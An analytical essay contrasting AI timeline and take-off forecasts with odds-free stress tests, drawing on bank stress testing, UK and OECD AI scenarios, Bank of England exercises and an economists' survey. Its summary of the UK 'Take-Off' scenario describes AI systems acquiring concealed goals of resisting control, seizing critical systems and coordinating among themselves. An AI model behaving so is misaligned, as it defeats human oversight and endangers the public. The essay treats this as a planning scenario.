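# Scenario stress tests and forecasts of AI timelines and take-off speed

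## What a forecast says and what a stress test says

How likely is very fast progress in artificial intelligence, and would a given plan hold up if it came? Governments, AI companies and researchers need answers to both questions, and they use different tools to get them. Forecasters estimate the likelihood. A *forecast* is a statement of how likely one or more outcomes are, which anyone can later score against what happened. Planners who want to know whether a plan would hold up run a *stress test*: they assume a severe scenario and work out how the plan, or the institution behind it, would fare. Bank supervisors do this when they assume a deep recession and calculate which banks would run short of capital. A *scenario* is a described course of events, with or without a probability. (Engineers also talk of "stress-testing" an AI model when they feed it hostile prompts to see whether it misbehaves,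 which is a different activity.)

In most of this work, the extreme scenario is that AI overtakes human experts within a few years. Some analysts want planners to test their plans against it without asking how likely it is, others want a probability attached, and others prefer to describe in detail the course of events they find most likely. Part of this disagreement comes from confusing different kinds of statement.

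### Timelines and take-off speed

An *AI timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but forecasters define AGI differently, and the estimated date depends heavily on which definition they use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 when the question was about machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 when it was about the full automation of labour.

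*Take-off speed* is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra takes the classic definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It measures the time from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to when it could readily automate 100%. AI that can do all of those tasks is more or less AGI, so Davidson's take-off ends about where Bostrom's starts. Two people who both forecast "a three-year take-off" could therefore mean periods that hardly overlap.

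The date of AGI and the speed of what follows are separate matters. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman (2023) laid out the combinations in a two-by-two grid, with AGI soon or late and take-off slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought soon-and-slow the safest. Cotra shows the separation by comparing people who share a timeline, in which AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in mid-2028. Those who expect a fast take-off think that AI will then improve itself to something unfathomably superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produce technology that would have taken humans centuries. Those who expect a "slow" take-off think the change will take years, because AI must also automate the physical side of its own production before the feedback loop starts. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect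 no take-off at all, because they think AI will speed research up modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

AGI could also arrive late and then advance very fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is drawn to this possibility because the world would by then have accumulated vast amounts of computing power for the first AGI to use. In the model, however, short timelines tend to go with fast take-offs, though Kokotajlo is not sure the model is right about that. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise argues that if AI research is fully automated only by 2045, take-off will probably be slower than it would have been after an earlier arrival. Arrival date and take-off speed may well be correlated, but forecasters have not settled the direction of the correlation, and nobody can infer the speed from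 the date. Some models forecast only one of the two. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers the time until AI can automate coding or AI research and explicitly excludes take-off.

The term "slow take-off" makes things worse because it sounds like "AGI is a long way off". *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* says its writer long understood it that way. But a smooth take-off could easily finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because AI at each stage helps to build the next.

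### Odds and losses

A forecaster gives p(*s*), the probability of a scenario *s*. A stress test gives L(*a*, *s*), the loss under plan *a* if *s* happens. The loss can be financial costs, deaths or any other harm the planner wants to avoid, as long as it is measured in the same unit throughout.

Suppose a government agency has two plans. Under plan A, it keeps its present staff and writes rules as problems appear. Under plan B, it pays now for a standing AI emergency team with legal powers ready to use. Two forecasters disagree about the odds.

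| | AI progress stalls | Steady progress | Very fast progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p(s), forecaster 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| p(s), forecaster 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| L(A, s) | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| L(B, s) | 15 | 15 | 40 |

A stress test against very fast progress gives the numbers 100 and 40, and plan B looks much better. That result is the same whichever forecaster is right. To choose between the plans on average, the agency needs the expected loss, which multiplies each loss by the probability of its scenario and adds up:

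Expected loss of plan *a* = Σ p(s) × L(a, s), summed over all scenarios *s*.

With forecaster 1's odds, plan A has an expected loss of 16 and plan B 17.5, so the agency should keep plan A. With forecaster 2's odds, the expected losses are 26 and 20, so it should switch to plan B. The losses in each scenario are the same for both forecasters, so the agency also needs the odds to choose a plan. If the probability of steady progress stays at 60%, the plans have equal expected losses when the probability of very fast progress is 12%. This is the *break-even probability*, above which the preparation is worthwhile.

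A change in the losses can also change which plan is better, even if the odds stay the same. Suppose the agency uses forecaster 2's odds but finds that its emergency team would take too long to assemble, which it could not have learned from any forecast of AI progress. If L(B, very fast) is therefore 90 instead of 40, plan B's expected loss rises to 30 and plan A is again the better choice.

In finance, the two kinds of number also come from separate work. The International Actuarial Association (2025) describes stress tests as a complement to the capital models that apply probabilities to scenarios. Bolder (2022) writes in *Thoughts on Stress Testing* that a stress scenario is an event in one's probability space, but that we do not know how to assign it a probability. In November 2025, economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) tried to establish how severe Europe's bank stress scenarios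 had been. Bank losses alone would not have shown this, so they used macroeconomic models to locate each scenario within a forecast distribution. By that measure, the 2023 and 2025 scenarios were the harshest.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give an AI example of L(a, s) without p(s). They list 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and propose to rate each one against a library of scenarios: whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it works and what harm it causes as a side effect. The pilot covers only 13 of the 65, so its ratings mainly illustrate the method. The scenarios have no weights, though anyone with a forecast could add them later. But several of the rankings use the share of scenarios in which a capability helps, which is equivalent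 to giving every scenario the same p(s). A planner who looks only at the worst case avoids this assumption but ignores all the other scenarios.

The formula also has conditions that real scenarios often fail to meet. A fully detailed story has a probability close to zero, so each *s* has to stand for a family of similar futures. The families must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible future. Sometimes very few scenarios are needed. The ECB explained in January 2025 that one upside and one downside scenario with equal probabilities can represent a symmetric forecast distribution. The five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) can't be used in the formula as they stand, because they overlap by design and have no assigned likelihoods.

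The plan may also change the scenario's probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of 20% gives a decision-maker little idea whether a given action would change that probability. Buying a fire engine does not make fires more likely, but a plan to slow AI development is meant to change p(s). For such plans, the formula needs p(s | a), the probability of *s* given that plan *a* goes ahead.

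Sometimes people cannot agree on the probabilities p(s), or even on the list of possible outcomes, a situation called *deep uncertainty*. One of the main disputes is how far AI progress fits that description.

### Mode, median and tail

Forecasters rarely publish a whole distribution of dates. They usually quote one number from it, and which number they pick matters a good deal. Take this invented distribution for the arrival of AGI:

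| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 10% | 27% |
| 2030 | 8% | 35% |
| 2031 | 7% | 42% |
| 2032 | 6% | 48% |
| 2033 | 5% | 53% |
| 2034–2040 | 17% | 70% |
| 2041–2065 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2065, or never | 10% | |

The *mode* is the single most likely value, here 2028. (The row for 2041–2065 has a higher probability, but it covers 25 years at under 1% each.) The *median* is the date with a 50% chance on either side, here 2033. The *tails* are the unlikely values at either end. This distribution has a short left tail, since AGI cannot arrive in the past, and a long right tail, which puts the median five years after the mode. A forecaster with this distribution can call 2028 the most likely year and still give an 83% chance that AGI comes later.

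Real forecasts have this shape. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance that AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085. The median is five years after the 10% date, but the 90% date is more than fifty years after the median.

Anyone who compares one forecast's mode with another's median will see a change of mind that may not have happened. In the invented table, that switch alone would move the AGI date five years later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspapers that made roughly this mistake. They compared the old most likely year from *AI 2027*, the group's detailed story of the near future, with a new figure calculated from median inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved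 from 2028 to the end of 2030, but readers could not work out the size of that shift from the newspapers' comparison.

The long right tail contains futures in which progress stalls, and a plan can fail in these too. In the agency's table, plan B wastes 15 if AI stalls. A finance ministry that counts on AI-driven growth to pay its pensions would lose a lot more. Sarma and colleagues write that a stall could come from a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. They expect a long stall to shift the strategic questions from AGI dates to innovation policy and competitiveness, but like much of this literature, they don't develop the case. The Government Office for Science, however, includes scenarios ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". In December 2025 Kokotajlo, whose timelines are short, still gave a 6% chance that there would be no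 AGI in 2050.

### Five kinds of statement

An *unconditional forecast* takes every scenario into account, weighted by its probability. A *conditional forecast* covers only what happens if a stated scenario comes true. Economists often use conditional forecasts. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (2018), a set of slides from a central-bank conference, describes the standard question as how the forecasts of other variables change if one variable follows a different path. Lifland's take-off numbers are also conditional. He gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of AI being able to do all of a company's coding, and a 60% chance within three years, regardless of when AI reaches that point.

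People often confuse these forecasts with three other things, none of which need carry a probability for the scenario.

| | What it claims | Does it carry a probability? | What would show it to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional forecast | How likely an outcome is, all scenarios considered | Yes | Poor calibration over many forecasts; one event refutes it only if the stated odds were 0% or 100% |
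| Conditional forecast | How likely an outcome is if a stated scenario comes true | Yes for the outcome, no for the scenario | Poor calibration over the cases in which the condition came true; the other cases do not count |
| Best-guess story | That events will go roughly like this, as far as the authors can tell | Usually not for the story as a whole | Events that depart from it early and in ways that matter |
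| Exploratory scenario | That events could go like this | No | A contradiction inside it, or proof that it cannot happen |
| Stress test | That plan *a* would suffer loss L(a, s) if *s* happened | No | A mistake about how the plan works, or a similar real event in which the plan fares differently |

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely will happen. Checking calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and there are none yet for AGI.

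The exploratory scenario makes the weakest claim in the table. The Open Risk Manual, a reference work on risk management, defines scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts, and *Polyscene* (2026) describes scenario planning as preparing for the future without trying to forecast it. Such a scenario has not failed if its events never happen. A best-guess story can look identical, with the same dates and invented companies, but its authors are claiming that its events will probably happen.

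Stress tests are hard to check for a different reason, which is that the exact scenario never happens. GARP (2022), an association of risk professionals, imagines two teams whose models give different losses for the same portfolio in the same scenario. In a laboratory, one could run the scenario many times and see which team came closer. In the world, one can only measure how near real events came to the scenario. Tasche, in *Stress tests*, adds that banks tend to report a single loss figure even when a wide range of outcomes is compatible with the scenario, depending on how one reads it. L(a, s) is therefore also an estimate, and its error is larger when the scenario is vague. In the 2024 wargames about AGI that Sarma and colleagues describe, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

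## The case for testing plans against extreme scenarios without giving them odds

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invents a severe recession and calculates how much the country's large banks would lose in it. It does not say how likely the recession is. People who want governments to test plans against very fast AI progress without estimating its odds can cite this as a working example. Bank stress tests are also far more developed than any equivalent for AI, so they are useful for learning what the method needs.

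### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

The Federal Reserve first decides how bad the recession should be, using written rules it calls guides. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) explains how it applied them this time. Under current conditions, unemployment must rise to at least 10%, from 4.5% at the end of 2025. House prices must fall less when houses are cheaper relative to incomes, and in 2026 the guide gave a fall of about 30%. Share prices must fall further if they have recently risen a lot. They gained about 16% over 2025, so they lose about 58% in the scenario. Where guides give only a range, the Fed mostly picked values in or near the upper third. Commercial property prices, for example, fall 39%, within a guide range of 30% to 45%.

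A small economic model then generates much of the rest of the scenario. It calculates a 4.6% fall in GDP from the path of unemployment, using the usual relationship between jobs and output, and it has similar rules for inflation and short-term interest rates. For the euro area, the UK and Japan, the Fed copied how far GDP fell below expectations in the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

None of these steps involves a probability. The Fed makes the scenario harsher when the economy is growing or asset prices have risen, so that the test does not amplify booms and slumps.

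In the finished scenario, investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk, and two-thirds of the fall in share prices comes in the first quarter. Households and companies then cut their spending, and unemployment peaks in the third quarter of 2027. The Fed runs financial data from each bank through its own models to project the bank's losses, revenues and expenses under the scenario, and from these its capital (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading operations must also absorb a sudden market shock, and some must absorb the default of their largest counterparty.

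The main measure of capital is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank as a share of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that the 32 banks in the test would lose a total of nearly $708 billion. Their combined ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, and every bank would stay above the regulatory minimum of 4.5%. The drop was smaller than in recent years, even though shares and commercial property fell further than in the 2025 scenario. Loan losses rose, but the banks had earned more interest during 2025. The Fed's models carry some of that extra income into the recession, so the result depends on the models as well as the scenario.

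The Fed normally uses the results, in part, to set the *stress capital buffer*, an extra layer of capital that each bank must hold. But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would keep the current buffers until 2027, so that it could first use public comments to correct any deficiencies in its models. In the same announcement, it warned that the scenarios "should not be interpreted as predictions of future economic conditions", though some of the press has interpreted them that way. The Fed says that even its baseline scenario, which follows the average of private forecasts, is not its own forecast.

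All 32 banks are tested against the same recession. Because the scenario has no odds attached, no bank can get out of the test by arguing that 10% unemployment is unlikely, and the supervisors don't have to agree on the odds first.

But the Fed's test works because of other things that AI scenarios lack. The Fed has a loss in dollars for every bank, a minimum ratio that separates a pass from a fail, and legal power to act on the result. It also can't entirely avoid judging likelihood. In a normal year, a harsher scenario would force banks to hold more capital, which has a cost. If the Fed's scenario has shares fall 58% rather than 90%, the Fed has in effect decided that a 90% fall is too unlikely to justify the extra capital.

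### How plausible is "severe but plausible"?

Supervisors often say that a stress scenario should be "severe but plausible". Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, turned the phrase into mathematics. Let r be a list of changes in the things that a bank's losses depend on, such as share prices and house prices, and let L(r) be the loss with the bank's present portfolio. The average changes are μ. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each item varies and how closely the items move together. The worst plausible scenario is then the r that solves this problem:

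maximise L(r) subject to (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ) ≤ k²

With one variable, the constraint only requires r to lie within k standard deviations of its average. With several, it also accounts for correlation. If shares and house prices usually fall together, a scenario in which both fall counts as more plausible than one in which shares fall and house prices rise.

Suppose a bank loses £1 million for each percentage point that shares fall and £2 million for each point that house prices fall. The average change in both is zero, the standard deviations are 20 points for shares and 10 for house prices, and the correlation is 0.5. If k is 2, shares fall 35% and house prices fall 17% in the worst scenario, and the bank loses £69 million. If the correlation is zero instead, they fall 28% and 14%, and the bank loses £57 million.

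The search can find dangerous combinations that nobody would have thought to test. However, it reintroduces likelihood, because someone has to choose k. If the changes follow a normal distribution, k = 2 includes about 86% of outcomes in the two-variable example. With 28 variables, the number in the Fed's scenarios, the same k would include fewer than one outcome in ten million, so the analyst can't simply reuse a value of k from one problem in another. Breuer and his co-authors proposed a measure of plausibility that avoids this difficulty, but it is still derived from the probability distribution of r.

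In a *reverse stress test*, a bank starts from its own failure and looks for what would cause it. Suppose the invented bank fails once it has lost £100 million, and the correlation is again 0.5. The most plausible route to failure is a 50% fall in shares together with a 25% fall in house prices, which is 2.9 standard deviations from the average. British regulators require banks to run reverse stress tests, which can be done without the algebra.

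For AI, I think this is the more promising of the two methods, but only in its informal version. The agency that might pay for a standing AI emergency team, for example, has a plan that fails if the team can't assemble in time. Very fast AI progress could cause that, but so could a cyberattack on the government's phones, or AI companies hiring away half of the team's specialists. Officials who disagree completely about take-off can still agree on that list, and they may well find that the plan fails in ordinary futures.

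The formal version doesn't carry over to AI take-off, because nobody has data on one. An analyst estimating Σ for shares and house prices has decades of data, including several crashes. One could measure how computing power, spending and AI performance have moved together since 2010, but those relationships may no longer hold in a take-off, when AI starts to do the research itself. Anyone who fills in μ and Σ anyway is making a forecast by judgement. Finance has a milder form of this problem because severe crises are rare, and the foreign part of the Fed's scenario relies heavily on just one of them.

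### The UK government's AI scenarios

In AI scenario work, experts decide what counts as plausible by discussing it. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science produced with two other parts of the UK government in June 2026, is the clearest example. It starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well:

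- capability: how fast AI improves, and at what
- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries can build the best systems, and who can use them
- security: whether AI stays under control, and how far malicious people can exploit it
- adoption: how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do alone
- labour displacement: whether AI replaces workers or helps them
- global cooperation: how far countries work together on AI.

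The method dates from an earlier set of scenarios, which the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That set had only five uncertainties, because labour displacement was still part of adoption. The office defined two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or inconsistent, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

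For 2026 the office put each uncertainty on a five-point scale and rewrote all the scenarios. It also added one, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. So the office chose its scenarios for variety and balance, and the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't measure how likely that kind of future is.

"Take-Off" is the extreme case. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform human experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs happen within years. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs. The US controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and the race between them pushes safety aside. During training, the systems pick up concealed goals of resisting control and gaining influence. By 2030, the AI systems have significant control over critical systems and can coordinate with one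 another.

In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current designs reach their limits. AI companies' valuations fall in a market correction that holds back UK growth for a while but does not cause a recession. Job losses are mostly limited to junior staff and certain sectors. Organisations use AI widely but don't trust it with much autonomy, partly because of public opposition and legal liability.

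Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and speeds up AI research without fully automating it. The lowest score on the office's capability scale still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The office also warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared if a breakthrough comes in the 2030s.

All five scenarios leave out any action by the UK government because departments are supposed to test policies against them. If Take-Off already included a British law on frontier AI, nobody could use it to compare the world with and without that law. This omission makes the scenarios less realistic as descriptions of what will happen, because a British government that saw AI systems taking over critical infrastructure would presumably do something. That would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it matters less in a stress test, as long as everyone remembers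 that the scenario shows what happens if the UK does not respond.

The office tells departments to use the set as a common baseline and to write their own, more specific versions by asking "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" They can then see how different policies would perform in each future and how those policies would need to change. The office also suggests using the scenarios for contingency planning, for early warnings and for challenging orthodox thinking. In the notation used earlier, the office supplies the *s* and each department works out L(a, s) for itself. The Fed supplies the *s* and also works out L(a, s), which takes most of the effort.

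A plan can also pass in all five scenarios and still fail in a future that the set leaves out. The office acknowledges one such gap, which is that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption. Adoption could stay low even with very capable AI if access is restricted or if laws and habits hinder its use. A finance ministry that relies on AI-driven growth would want to test that case.

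### Why the office gives no odds

The office treats estimates of likelihood as outside its scope. It argues for using scenarios because of deep uncertainty, "where outcomes and even the range of possibilities are unknown". It contrasts this with risk. A roulette player faces risk, because she knows every possible outcome and its odds. The office writes that uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921. On this view, scenarios let officials test a policy without pretending to know the odds, and make people think about futures other than the one most of them expect.

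This argument is stronger for some of the six uncertainties than for others. There is no track record to show whether AI systems will hide their goals and coordinate against their operators, but there is data on the speed of progress. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, for the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. That length grew from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office rightly cautions that software tasks may not represent other kinds of work. The trend doesn't settle how fast AI will progress, but it should still make Take-Off more likely than it looked in 2023, and a stall would make it less likely.

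The office does judge likelihood elsewhere in the same document. It writes that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier. It also judged likelihood when it threw out implausible combinations. It declines only to rank the five remaining scenarios, and its general argument about uncertainty doesn't quite explain why it could make the other judgements but not that one.

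### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, took a similar approach for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Theirs is a working paper, so it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but the OECD says that it contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They describe four trajectories:

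- Progress Stalls: AI does many tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- Progress Slows: AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress Continues: AI does many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month, within bounds that people set.
- Progress Accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategy as circumstances change, though robots mostly still lag behind people.

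The authors also decline to assign probabilities to these trajectories, "given the uncertainty regarding future AI trajectories". The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. But the paper does claim that all four trajectories are plausible and that the evidence isn't good enough to discount any of them. That is a weak claim about likelihood, but a government that accepts it can't dismiss very fast progress as science fiction and leave it out of its plans. The government still can't tell whether to treat acceleration as a 3% or a 40% chance.

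The two sets line up fairly well, except at the slow end:

| What happens to AI capabilities by 2030 | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They stay roughly where they were in late 2025 | No scenario | Progress Stalls |
| They improve more slowly than before | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Progress Slows |
| They keep improving rapidly | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress Continues |
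| They improve much faster | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates |

The OECD paper covers a wider range of capabilities, scoring each trajectory on nine abilities, from language to robotics. It also has eight variants in which some abilities advance faster than others, such as "Digital-Only AI". But it covers society in much less detail. Two of the British scenarios have the same slow progress in AI, but in one of them, "Open Frontier", freely available models lead to widespread cyberattacks and other misuse. A department that looked only at the speed of progress would miss that difference.

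The bottom of the OECD's range is already out of date, because it is based on information up to October 2025 and AI systems have improved since then. Progress could still stall, but it would now stall at a higher level than the OECD describes. Even scenarios without odds need updating as the facts they start from change.

### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

The Bank of England runs stress tests of the financial system and now has to decide how to include AI in them. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* reported that the Bank planned to war-game an AI shock in which large numbers of people lose their jobs and many businesses fail. According to an unnamed source, it would also consider adding the results to its tests of banks, because unemployed borrowers and failing companies might default on their loans.

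A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter to the committee dated 1 April 2026 (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that the Bank was already running scenario analyses and simulations. One focus was herding. If many firms' AI trading agents react to bad news in the same way, they could all sell at once and make a crash worse.

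The Bank has also included an AI downturn in a full stress exercise. Its current system-wide exercise examines how a severe global recession would spread through private markets, where companies raise money away from public exchanges. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes the scenario as a "severe but plausible" supply and geopolitical shock in which AI companies lose value and AI development falls behind. The exercise should finish in 2027.

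This part of the scenario is more like Slow Burn than Take-Off. It makes sense for a central bank to start there. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) points out that the share prices of AI companies depend on highly uncertain forecasts of strong long-term earnings. If investors changed their minds and prices fell, borrowed money and the concentration of the market in a few companies could make the fall much worse. The Bank can estimate the damage from such a fall with its existing tools. It is much harder to estimate loan losses in a world where AI outperforms every human expert. But a financial system that could survive an AI bust might not survive a boom that put a large share of mortgage holders out of work.

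According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank then confirmed in November that its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The test will assess how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. A separate exercise, scheduled for December 2026, will examine how the financial authorities would coordinate if several such incidents happened at once.

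The reason for the focus on cyber appears in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), where the Bank writes that recent incidents have shown how difficult it is to control AI agents, both singly and in groups, and that cyber and operational risks have become a more prominent threat to financial stability.

The 2027 test therefore does not directly test very fast AI progress or mass unemployment. Those scenarios would fit better in the next system-wide exercise. In October, Claims Journal reported that AI was among the options for that exercise but that the Bank had not decided.

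### Which scenario comes first?

The main objection to scenarios without odds is that planners can't use them to decide what to do first. The agency in the earlier example couldn't choose between its two plans from the losses alone. Calling the scenarios "plausible" wouldn't have helped, because that label covers scenarios with very different odds.

People who receive a set of scenarios without odds will also tend to supply their own. An official who sees that one of the five British scenarios involves a take-off may treat it as a 20% chance, although the experts voted for variety. Another may find Take-Off so vivid that she thinks about little else, or so strange that she ignores it. Nobody can check these odds if they are never stated. An institution that can run only a few tests also needs some basis for choosing its scenarios. Business Quarter mentions a survey by the Bank of England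 and another regulator, in which 88% of the financial firms that responded expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Beliefs about likelihood probably played some part in the Bank's choice of a cyber scenario.

Foresight practitioners reply that the point is to find measures that work in many futures, and that choosing them doesn't require odds. The Government Office for Science calls such measures "robust actions". *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), makes the same case with five scenarios that run from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. CFG selected them partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, so that policymakers could look for solutions that hold up across the range. For instance, deciding in advance who can order an AI system to be shut off would be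 useful in the Take-Off scenario and during the cyberattacks in Open Frontier.

I find this argument convincing for cheap measures, but less so for expensive ones that help in only one scenario, like the agency's emergency team. There are rules for choosing between such plans without probabilities, but each has to replace them with something else.

Practitioners can also say that a government doesn't have to choose now. It can watch for early signs of each scenario and spend the money when one starts to come true. That is sensible if progress is slow enough to leave time between the warning and the event. The approach is weakest in a fast take-off, which is the scenario the stress test is supposed to prepare for, because there may be hardly any time between the two, and an emergency team that takes two years to recruit and train would arrive too late.

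Hobbs and colleagues' remaining argument is that a number would do harm. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, and an official figure of, say, 5% could give ministers an excuse to stop thinking about the scenario. That could well happen, but a 5% chance of disaster is not a reason to ignore it, and people buy fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely. Economists have been willing to put 14% on a scenario of rapid AI progress, and a forecaster with little confidence can give a wide range. Even a range of 5% to 30% would be useful to the agency. Its break-even probability of 12% falls inside that range, so the case for the emergency team is open, and better evidence about the odds could settle it.

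## The case for giving extreme scenarios odds and forecasting within them

Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance in a survey that took each respondent about eight hours. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people who ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the US economy. Respondents first gave unconditional forecasts, then forecast the same quantities under each of three scenarios for AI progress and said how likely each scenario was.

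The main alternative to a stress test without odds is for forecasters to give the extreme scenario a probability and predict what would happen within it. They still keep the scenario separate from their main forecast.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
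- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

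An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as a person can. Adoption is separate, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical problems could delay it.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16%, the superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. Individual economists differed much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

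The 14% is respondents' estimate of how likely a panel of experts would be to pick the rapid scenario as the best overall match for the real world, which isn't quite the probability that everything in its description comes true. A 2030 in which AI can do all office work but robots still struggle with stairs might qualify. The scenario also has no upper limit, so the 14% includes superintelligence. The expected-loss formula requires families of futures like this, but this one is very broad. A planner who worries only about a take-off to superintelligence needs a smaller number, which the survey didn't collect.

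The respondents may also be unrepresentative. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and 147 finished the survey, some of whom they later excluded. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, but that can't correct for any difference in outlook between people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts and the other experts. The odds may be out of date as well. A separate expert panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher odds than this survey's respondents had given between October and February.

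### What the economists expect

These are the median economist's forecasts. The growth figures are annual averages over five years. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, currently about 62%.

| | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
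| 80% interval for 2045–2049 | 0.4% to 5.0% | – | – | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| 80% interval for 2050 | 50.0% to 65.0% | – | – | 45.5% to 61.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 10% chance that the outcome falls above it. Respondents gave these intervals only for the unconditional and rapid cases. The intervals in the table are the medians of the economists' individual bounds, so they show how unsure a typical economist is but leave out most of the disagreement between economists. When Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's distributions, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation in the rapid scenario would be below 45% in 2050.

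A growth rate of 3.5% adds up to a large difference by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, puts the US economy that year at $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. The gap is 25%, about as much as the economy has grown since 2016. The economists also attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

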